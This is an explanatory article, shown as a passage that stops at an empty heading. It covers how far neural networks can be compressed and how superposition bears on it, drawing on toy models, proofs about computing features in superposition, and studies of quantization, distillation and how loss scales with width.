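# How far large neural networks can be compressed, and what superposition has to do with it

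## What it means to make a capable network smaller

Compressing a neural network means replacing a trained network with a smaller one that does the same work. People usually do this to reduce the hardware a network needs. A language model with seven billion adjustable numbers takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which is more memory than most phones have available, and the largest models are many times bigger. Compression also bears on the open question of whether large networks need their size to do things that nobody has reproduced in a much smaller network or in one written by hand. One possible reason they might need it is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. A network that relies on superposition has less unused capacity than its size suggests, and its parts are hard to interpret.

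### A network with four weights

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A network with one input x, a middle layer of two neurons, and one output can compute the absolute value of x. The upper neuron multiplies x by 1, the lower neuron multiplies x by −1, and each applies ReLU to its result. The output multiplies each neuron's result by 1 and adds them. For x = 5, the neurons give 5 and 0, so the output is 5. For x = −3, they give 0 and 3, so the output is 3.

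The four multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters, and the number of parameters is the network's size. (Most networks also add an adjustable constant at each neuron, which counts as a parameter too.) The middle layer has two neurons, so its width is two. The numbers they produce, such as (0, 3), are the layer's activations, and they define a point in a plane. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons define a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

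Training finds the weights automatically, starting from random values. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, known as the loss. If the upper neuron's weight were 0.5 instead of 1, an input of 2 would produce an output of 1 instead of 2, for a squared error of 1. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token.

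### Features and superposition

Researchers who study the inside of a trained network usually describe its activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The exact definition is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical pattern that a protein-folding model had found and chemists had not. They settled loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still listed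 the missing definition among the field's open problems. Any count of a model's features therefore depends on the definition used.

Most work treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. If "in French" has one direction and "mentions a dog" another, a French sentence about a dog produces activations close to the sum of the two. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means using more than m directions, so that some of them overlap.

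*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Three primaries have to share a plane, so red gets the direction (1, 0), and green and blue get the directions 120 degrees to either side of it. The reading for red is how far a point lies along the red direction. Pure green therefore gives a reading of −1/2 for red, although it contains none, and this false reading is called interference. ReLU turns the −1/2 into zero, so any single primary comes through correctly. But a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point as a dark red at one third strength. If no colour may contain more than two of the primaries, every point stands for one colour.

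Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single number equal to the value of one minus the value of the other. Reading a positive number as one feature and a negative number as the other fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p², and the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an error of p. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping one. Sharing has the lower error as long as p is below one half. Many features of real text are present far less than 5% of the time. For example, Elhage and colleagues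 point out that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

### Why a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make a network hard to interpret because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

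Superposition produces polysemantic neurons wherever there are more features than neurons, and *Zoom In* offered it as their likely cause. Polysemanticity concerns what individual neurons respond to, while superposition concerns the directions of features, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that does not mention neurons. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a single decoding procedure can still recover every feature to within a stated error.

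A neuron can respond to two features without the features interfering. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so there is no interference, and rotating them back recovers everything.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to build networks without superposition, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why using a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for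 an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. The four features are still not in superposition, because the neuron's output is the same for A and B.

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights placed several features on one neuron and training left them there, although the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

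Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers in which something, typically a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately, makes the individual coordinates special. Nothing does this in a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. If you applied any reversible linear transformation to the embedding and undid it in the next layer's weights, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful, but the embedding can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

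In layers that do have neurons, superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that represent 200 features. Every neuron is polysemantic because it represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes, which must be ruled out before inferring superposition from them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and in late 2026 researchers were disputing how common polysemantic neurons are.

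### Four routes and three goals

There are four main ways to get a smaller network. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained network. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the file shrinks but the parameter count stays the same. Writing by hand means that a person or a program sets the weights directly, without training, so that the network carries out a known procedure.

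Whichever route they take, people may want different things from the result. They may want a network that gives the same output as the original for every input, or only one that gets the same score on a set of tasks. A third goal is a description of the network that is short enough for a person to follow. The absolute-value network shows how these goals differ. If its lower neuron is deleted, the two remaining weights still give the right answer for every positive number, but zero for every negative one. The halved network therefore gets full marks on a test made up of positive numbers, even though it computes a different function. The third goal can be met without a network, since "drop the minus sign" describes the original completely.

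A compressed model can earn the same score as the original without behaving the same way. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, where they quantized five small language models. Storing one of them, Teuken-7B, at 4 bits per weight moved its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, from 68.9% to 68.7%. Yet 4.84% of its answers, about 89 of 1,838, had switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. The model's predictions for the next token had changed much more, and 56% of the total probability would have to be moved to restore the original predictions. That figure covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have no bearing on the question, so it measures distance from the original rather than harm. A score can even be stable because it measures very little. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions,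 two of the smaller models answered "true" every time and scored 62.2% at every level of precision.

The hidden changes can matter to users. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observed the same switching of answers under several compression methods, and found that compressed models with similar accuracy were significantly worse at writing free-form replies.

Distillation shows more clearly that a network's function is distinct from its score, because a student can outscore its teacher and a perfect copy could not. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues gave a student the same architecture as its teacher, an image classifier, so that a perfect copy was possible. The student still fell well short of copying its teacher, and with a small training set it was more accurate than the teacher. Adding training images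 brought its predictions closer to the teacher's but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is stronger than any one of them, closer imitation helped slightly. For language models, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), found no reliable link in mathematical reasoning between how well a student did and how often it agreed with its teacher. They also report that good students often reason differently from their teachers, but they judged this by overlap in wording, so a student that made the same argument in other words would be counted as reasoning differently.

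A smaller network is not necessarily easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, tiny by current standards, and called its type the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". To make the layer readable, they expanded its activations into 4,096 features. Such expansions usually have more parameters than the layer they describe, according to Sharkey and colleagues, so making a network easier to understand can mean making it larger.

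A good description of a network can also leave out some of what the network contains. Olah and colleagues worked out how certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, then set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, but the original also had many small weights whose role they did not understand.

### Two forms of the question

How far a capable network can shrink depends on what its parameters are for, and there are two rival accounts of this. On the memorisation account, most of a large model is stored detail, such as names, dates and stock phrases, and the general skill is fairly small. A small "cognitive core" should then be able to keep the skill and look the details up elsewhere. On the many-features account, the skill itself is made of an enormous number of features, each useful only occasionally, so it needs many parameters.

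Superposition supports the many-features account. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks people train are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise suggests that a polysemantic model could be a compressed version of a larger network in which each neuron represents one concept. If so, a trained model is already compressed, and there may be little room to shrink it further.

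If memorisation takes up most of a network's space, shrinking the network should remove facts but leave its ability to reason. If the network's skill instead consists of many rare features, the damage should spread across everything it does and show up first in unusual cases. Those cases hardly affect an average score, so stable benchmark results are weak evidence for the memorisation account.

Finding superposition in a model would not establish the many-features account either, because memorised facts can share dimensions just as the components of a skill can. Superposition also reduces the width a network needs, but not necessarily the number of parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that a narrow layer may need a very large number of weights to read its features back out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that researchers have trained a single fixed architecture to handle several unrelated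 tasks, so some networks clearly have spare capacity.

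## Proofs about how many features a network can hold and compute

The number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. If a network's design has to allow for any choice of new features, the number it can compute from the ones it holds grows only about as fast as the square of the width, which is roughly the number of parameters. Both results have been proved for simplified networks, and the limit on computing restricts some kinds of compression.

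### Holding features

A space of n dimensions has room for far more than n directions if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, guarantees that any m points fit into a space whose dimension is on the order of log m, with the distances between them almost unchanged. Applied to m perpendicular directions, it gives m almost perpendicular ones in a space with far fewer dimensions.

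This works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. We can give each feature a direction by tossing a coin for each of the n coordinates, writing +1 or −1, and scaling the result to length one. The overlap between two such directions is an average of n random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds a small number ε is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). With m features there are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than ε is below m²e^(−ε²n/2). Once n reaches 4 ln m/ε², this chance is below one, so some set of coin tosses must keep every overlap to at most ε. For overlaps of at most 0.1 (angles within six degrees of a right angle), about 5,500 dimensions are enough for a million features, and about 8,300 are enough for a billion.

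This calculation looks at features two at a time, but interference adds up when several are active. If k features are active and the total interference must stay below ε even in the worst case, each overlap must be below about ε/k, which multiplies the number of dimensions needed by k². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that no arrangement does much better if each feature has to be read as a weighted sum of the activations, because the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). A decoder that searches for the smallest combination of features that fits the activations needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. But a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply its nonlinear function, and Garg and colleagues showed that the nonlinear function hardly helps.

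Two features in superposition can have strongly overlapping directions, as long as the weights that read one feature are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the other. The common description of superposition, which requires the feature directions themselves to be nearly perpendicular, is stricter than necessary.

The k² factor comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every possible input. On a typical input, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. With random directions, the remaining interference is about √(k/n), or 0.06 for k = 20 active features in n = 5,500 dimensions.

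### Computing ANDs of pairs

A network mostly computes new features from existing ones. A simple case is the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. For example, a network might compute "question in French" from "question" and "in French". One ReLU neuron can do this by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1. The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is zero or negative, which ReLU turns into 0.

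*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how many neurons a network needs to compute the AND of every pair of m features when only a few are present at once. Using one neuron per pair would take about m²/2 neurons, or half a trillion for a million features. The paper's network instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from their total, so the neuron is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present.

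To read off "question in French", one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both "question" and "in French". If both features are present, every neuron in this group is active. If only one is present, a neuron in the group is active only when another present feature is also connected to it. That is rare when few features are present, so the average stays close to zero.

When the layer receives its inputs in superposition, the theorem for one layer shows that the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract is the width of a deep network that carries out many rounds of logic in sequence. Small errors in one round would grow in the next, so this network alternates its AND layers with layers that reduce the errors. It is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

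The logarithmic factors are large. If each feature has its own input, so that only the neurons are in superposition, the required width grows as log⁸ m. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion. That is a twentieth of the half trillion neurons needed with one neuron for each pair of features. For a thousand features, however, the same formula gives 97 million neurons, compared with 499,500 at one per pair. The formula also leaves out a constant and a factor for accuracy, so the theorem describes how the required width grows but can't be used to estimate the size of an actual network.

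Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found the exact constants for a related task, in which a separate threshold unit reads each AND directly from one stored vector. When k is large but log k is still small compared with log m, the vector needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and what counts as success. Making the expected number of errors approach zero can take more dimensions than making all the outputs correct with high probability, because a rare unlucky case can produce many errors at once. For 20 active features out of a million, their formulas give roughly 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions. This count excludes the half trillion threshold units needed to read the half trillion ANDs.

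The short description also depends on the task being fixed in advance. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. (They therefore warn that being able to read a feature from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it.) A short program with a random number generator could recreate such a layer, so its description is tiny. But a trained network's parameters have to specify which combinations of features it passes on and where.

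### The counting argument

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower bound on the number of bits needed to store a network's parameters. They considered a network design that must be able to compute any function in a large class, with the parameters determining which one. Since b bits have 2^b possible values, a design with b bits of parameters can compute at most 2^b different functions. If the class contains N functions, almost all of them need about log₂ N bits of parameters or more.

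Permutations are the simplest example. Suppose a layer receives a million features and has to send each one to a new position, with no two sharing a position. There are 1,000,000! ways to do this. Stirling's approximation, ln n! ≈ n ln n − n, gives

ln(1,000,000!) ≈ 13.816 million − 1 million = 12.816 million.

Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to about 18.5 million bits. At 4 bits per parameter, that is 4.6 million parameters, or between four and five per feature.

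A plain list of the new positions takes 20 bits per feature, or 20 million bits, which is close to the limit. Some permutations have shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in 500 can have a description even ten bits below the limit, and only about one in 2 to the power of nine million can have one half as long.

Recording which features are present takes far fewer bits, about 39 if two of the million are present. The layer's activations only have to carry those 39 bits, while its parameters have to contain the whole table of new positions. This is why representing features can take exponentially fewer resources than computing them.

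Allowing errors lowers the limit only moderately. Adler and Shavit proved that a design that may get a fraction ε < 1/2 of the inputs wrong still needs log₂ of ((1 − 2ε)m)! bits. For a million features and 10% errors, this is 14.5 million bits instead of 18.5 million. For the proof, they chose a set of permutations, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that computes one of these permutations with errors is therefore closer to it than to any other in the set, so the parameters must contain enough information to tell them apart.

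The same reasoning works for ANDs. If the design must be able to output the ANDs of m′ pairs of features in any order, its parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, because there are m′! orders. Two features picked at random usually do not form one of the chosen pairs, so a network that always output zero would nearly always be right on random inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore measured errors only on m′ test inputs, each of which completes exactly one pair.

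To convert the bound from bits to neurons, the proof assumes a fixed number of layers, an n-by-n weight matrix in each, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The parameters then hold on the order of n² bits, so computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Therefore n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or about 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons if the unknown constant is 1. This was the first proof that the number of features a network can compute must grow less than exponentially with the number of neurons.

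The network for all pairs computes about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the limit, because computing all pairs is a single fixed function, so the parameters do not have to encode which function from a class to compute. They add that a fair comparison would also count the resources needed to read the outputs.

### A network that comes close to the limit

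Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that can compute any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). For a million ANDs, with all constants set to 1, the construction needs about 20,000 neurons and the lower bound is about 4,500. The inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition.

In the simplest version, each input feature feeds only one AND, and at most two features are present at a time. The network works like this:

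1. Each input feature has a code, which is a random set of roughly log m of the n neurons. The input to the network is the sum of the codes of the features that are present.
2. The network recovers each feature by averaging the neurons in its code. The average is 1 if the feature is present and close to 0 if it is absent, because two random codes share few neurons.
3. Each output has its own random set of neurons, called a computational channel, and the network sends both of the output's inputs there. Suppose the channel for "question in French" consists of neurons 3, 8 and 17. If "question" is present, it adds 1 to each of these neurons, and "in French" does the same.
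4. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Neurons 3, 8 and 17 are now at 1 if both features are present and at 0 otherwise.
5. The network averages over each channel. A different channel that happens to include neuron 8 picks up only a fraction of the signal.
6. The network gives each output a new random code, adds up the codes as in step 1, and rounds the totals with further ReLU layers, so that small errors become exactly 0.

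Steps 2 and 5 can be done without storing a separate number for every feature, which would defeat the purpose. No nonlinear function comes between recovering the features and sending them to their channels, so the builder can multiply the two matrices together in advance. The product is a single n-by-n matrix, and the long list of features never appears in the finished network. Steps 5 and 6 can be combined in the same way.

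The rounding keeps errors from building up, so one can chain any number of these networks together. A random choice of codes occasionally fails, but with at most two features present, one can test every pair and draw new codes if any answer is wrong.

When a feature feeds many ANDs, its signals spread over many channels and collide with others. The basic method works for features that feed up to m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 when there are a million ANDs. When both inputs to an AND feed more ANDs than this cutoff, Adler and Shavit use a method closer to the one for all pairs, in which each input has a random set of neurons and the network reads an AND from the neurons its two inputs share. Pairs with one input above this cutoff and one below it need a mixture of the two methods. Features that feed more than √m′ ANDs also need an extra neuron that detects when two of them are present and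 shuts off that part of the network.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found channels of this kind in small networks that had learned Boolean expressions by ordinary training, though training could in principle find something entirely different. They completely explained several of these networks.

### What the limit means for compression

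Adler and Shavit present their lower bound as a limit on how far one can prune, quantize or distill a model "while preserving its expressibility". Expressibility is the range of functions that a model design could compute with different parameters. Someone who compresses a model usually wants to preserve only the function it has learned. The paper notes that its theorem gives no limit for any particular function.

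Some permutations of a million features, such as reversing their order or moving every feature up one place, can be described in a few words. They need millions of bits only in a design that must be able to compute all the other permutations too. The method taught in school for addition is also short, and it works for numbers of any length. Almost every permutation lacks such a short description, but the functions people train networks to compute are not chosen at random from all possible functions.

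How far a language model can be compressed therefore depends on whether what it has learned is more like a random permutation or a simple rule. Counting arguments cannot settle this, and there is no general way to check, because the length of an object's shortest description is uncomputable. Finding a much smaller model that does the same work would prove that a shorter description exists, but there may be one even if nobody finds such a model.

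Some of what a model stores probably is like a random permutation. No rule gives people's birthdays from their names, so a table of a million birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits however it is stored. The counting argument therefore applies most directly to memorised facts. The proofs are compatible with both the many-features and the memorisation accounts of a model's skill. On the many-features account, much of that skill could be as arbitrary as the birthdays, since a language has many idioms, exceptions and associations that follow no general rule, while on the memorisation account it is closer to addition, which follows a simple rule.

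Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend their bound to language models, which involves training a separate model of the same design on each of many copies of a text, with the words of each copy shuffled into a different order. If sufficiently different orders always produced clearly different functions, a text of r words would require on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They do not try to prove that premise, and it cannot hold for models of the usual size. Even allowing for repeated words, specifying one order of a trillion-word text takes roughly ten trillion bits. A model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each has only 112 billion bits, so a vast number of different orders would have to produce the same model. Even a successful proof would describe what the design can learn from shuffled text, whereas real text has structure that might make the resulting function easier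 to describe.

The bound does rule out a small design that can represent every function in a large class. Using fewer bits per parameter does not get around this, because the limit is on total bits. The 18.5 million bits for a permutation could be stored in 4.6 million parameters at 4 bits each or 1.2 million at 16 bits each if every bit is used, but trained parameters may hold much less information than their format allows.

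The sharpest version of the bound also assumes that the order of the outputs matters. Inside a network it often does not, because one can reorder the features in a layer and adjust the next layer's weights to match. Even then, the parameters must specify which pairs to combine. Choosing a million pairs from a million features takes about 20.4 million bits if the network must make no errors. With errors allowed, Adler and Shavit could prove only a weaker bound, proportional to m′, for error rates below one eighth.

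The lower bound holds when two or more features are present at a time, but the construction needs many more neurons as that number grows. To handle up to v present features, it needs more neurons by a factor of about v2^v log m. For ten features out of a million, this factor is about 200,000, which would make a network for a million ANDs far larger than one with a separate neuron for each AND. So there is no proof that a network can come near the lower bound with many features active. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether most features in real networks are sparse.

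Finally, both papers treat every feature as either present or absent. Real features may come in degrees, such as how positive a review is. The rounding step that stops errors from building up relies on every value being 0 or 1, so it would not work for such features without changes.

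## Small trained networks that pack features together

The proofs show that packed arrangements of features exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, researchers train networks small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data whose features they chose. Most of this work builds on a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, which packs extra features into a narrow layer when features are sparse and leaves them out when they are not.

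### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with a fixed probability, which sets how sparse the features are, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same grid with its rows and columns exchanged, measures h along each feature's direction. The biases b are adjustable constants, one per feature.

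Training reduces the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the experimenter sets the importance Iᵢ of each feature. Importance stands in for how much a real task would suffer if the network lacked that feature.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A model without a ReLU kept the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other 15, no matter how sparse the data was. A model with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but as the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones.

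### Five features in a plane

With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature present 5% of the time, the best solution found arranged the features' directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions two places apart are separated by 144 degrees and overlap by −0.81.

Suppose only A is present, with value 1, and every direction has length 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for A is 1, the readings for its neighbours B and E are 0.31, and those for C and D are −0.81. ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two small positive readings, but it would lower the reading for A to 0.69. The model can compensate by making the directions longer. With lengths of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, the output is exactly 1 for A and exactly 0 for the other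 four features.

The same weights fail when several features are present together:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbouring features strengthen each other when both are present. A and C nearly cancel when they occur together, so the model recovers neither and outputs some of B, which is absent. When all five are present, their directions add up to zero, so the model can't distinguish the input from an empty one.

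If each feature is present 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. For features that are always 0 or 1, the expected squared error of this pentagon is about 0.03 at 5%, compared with 0.14 for storing two features perfectly and replacing the other three with their averages. At 50%, the pentagon's error is about 1.5 and the alternative's is 0.75. The two errors are about equal when each feature is present a quarter of the time.

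Features that vary in strength are harder to pack together, because the bias subtracts the same amount from every reading. With the weights above, A at half strength gives 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained models therefore used only a slight negative bias, which left some interference.

### Dropping, sharing and dedicating

During training, the model drops a feature, packs it in with others, or gives it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues found that small changes in sparsity or importance can switch a feature abruptly from one outcome to another.

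They isolated this with two features and a single dimension, varying the second feature's importance from one tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten models at each setting and compared the results with the arrangement calculated to have the lowest loss.

Adding importance to the case of two features that share a single number shows where the jumps come from. Let p again be the probability that each feature is present, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second feature then gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and sharing, with weights of +1 and −1, gives (1 + I)p². At p = 0.05, dropping the second feature gives the lowest loss if I is below 0.053, dropping the first does if I is above 19, and sharing does in between. Each loss changes smoothly with I, but the best arrangement switches abruptly at these thresholds,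 so the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1 at I = 0.053.

The pentagon can collapse in the same way. When Elhage and colleagues made one of its features rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Past a certain point, the model dropped that feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Training did not reliably find the best arrangement, so they had to fit each of these two-dimensional models several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

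"Toy Models of Superposition" also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received in a larger model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. For directions of length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. Each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. The measured fractions clustered at these values and a few others, such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The paper warns that such neat shapes may be partly peculiar to the toy model.

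*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar division of dimensions in a simpler model. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the width. Shi and colleagues explain that features of intermediate importance share dimensions in this model only if the ratio of the average fourth power of a feature's value to the square of its average square is more than three. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability when present and 0 otherwise, the ratio is 1/p, where p is the probability that the feature is present. Sharing therefore requires such a feature to be present less than a third of the time. When the ratio is below three, every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

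The compressed layer in these models has no nonlinear function, so its coordinates are not strictly neurons. When Elhage and colleagues trained a version with ten features and five true neurons, the neurons changed from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser. When each feature was present 5% to 8% of the time, the model represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, it represented all ten, each as a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

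All these experiments used artificial data, mostly with independent features. Correlated features can behave differently. Shi and colleagues describe models in which features that often occur together have similar directions, and this overlap helps the model reconstruct them.

### How loss depends on width

If a network packs features together, a narrower one has to pack them more tightly. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of the toy model to calculate how much this increases the error. Their model had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The i-th most common feature appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that the common features account for more of the data.

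They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. With strong weight decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the common ones. When they reversed weight decay, so that training pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, the model represented nearly all 1,000 features.

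With weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model drops, so it is proportional to their total frequency. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, and there are many more features than dimensions, the total frequency of all but the m most common features falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). Halving the width then multiplies the loss by 2^(α−1), which is 2 for α = 2 but only 1.07 for α = 1.1. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

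With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. An active feature adds an error to another feature's reading in proportion to their overlap, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. For random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the squared overlap is the square of the second direction's first coordinate. The second direction has length 1, so its m squared coordinates add up to 1, and because the direction is random, each averages 1/m.

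The loss falls as one over the width m for many different frequency distributions because the frequencies do not appear in this calculation. But when a few features are far more common than the rest, training gives the common ones better directions, and the loss falls faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The authors' explanation for this faster fall is a conjecture that agrees with their measurements. Their 1/m argument also combines geometry with observation, since they could not solve for the trained weights.

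They then examined four families of released language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and looked at the output layer, which has one direction for each token. These models fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, which forces many of the directions to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as one over the width, m. They also subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on model size and found that the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Published results for the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling, gave an exponent of 0.88.

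Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak and strong superposition can be compared. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and weak superposition, halving the width from 2,000 to 1,000 would increase the total frequency of the dropped tokens, and therefore the loss, by only about 22%. Under strong superposition the loss would double, and the measured exponent of 0.91 gives a factor of 1.88.

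Agreement on an exponent does not establish the mechanism, however. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to one over the width. In that theory, many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and a wider network averages over more of them. They think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. The wider models they measured are also deeper, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output layer. The intermediate layers would contain most of the features that make up a skill, so the result does little to decide between the memorisation and many-features accounts.

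If the interference explanation is right, halving a model's width roughly doubles the part of its loss that depends on size. For example, if a model's loss is 2.0 and 0.2 of that depends on size, halving the width raises the 0.2 to about 0.38 and the total to about 2.18. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so a model with half the width has about a sixth of the parameters. Halving the parameter count instead would increase the size-dependent part of the loss by only about 27%.

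These figures compare models trained from the start at different sizes, so they do not directly show what happens when someone removes half the dimensions of a finished model or trains a narrow model in some better way. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones that have less of it. They expect such methods to lower the loss at every width without changing how quickly it falls as the width grows. They also predict that the one-over-width pattern will end once the width reaches the vocabulary size, if tokens are the right features to count.

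### Superposition with room to spare

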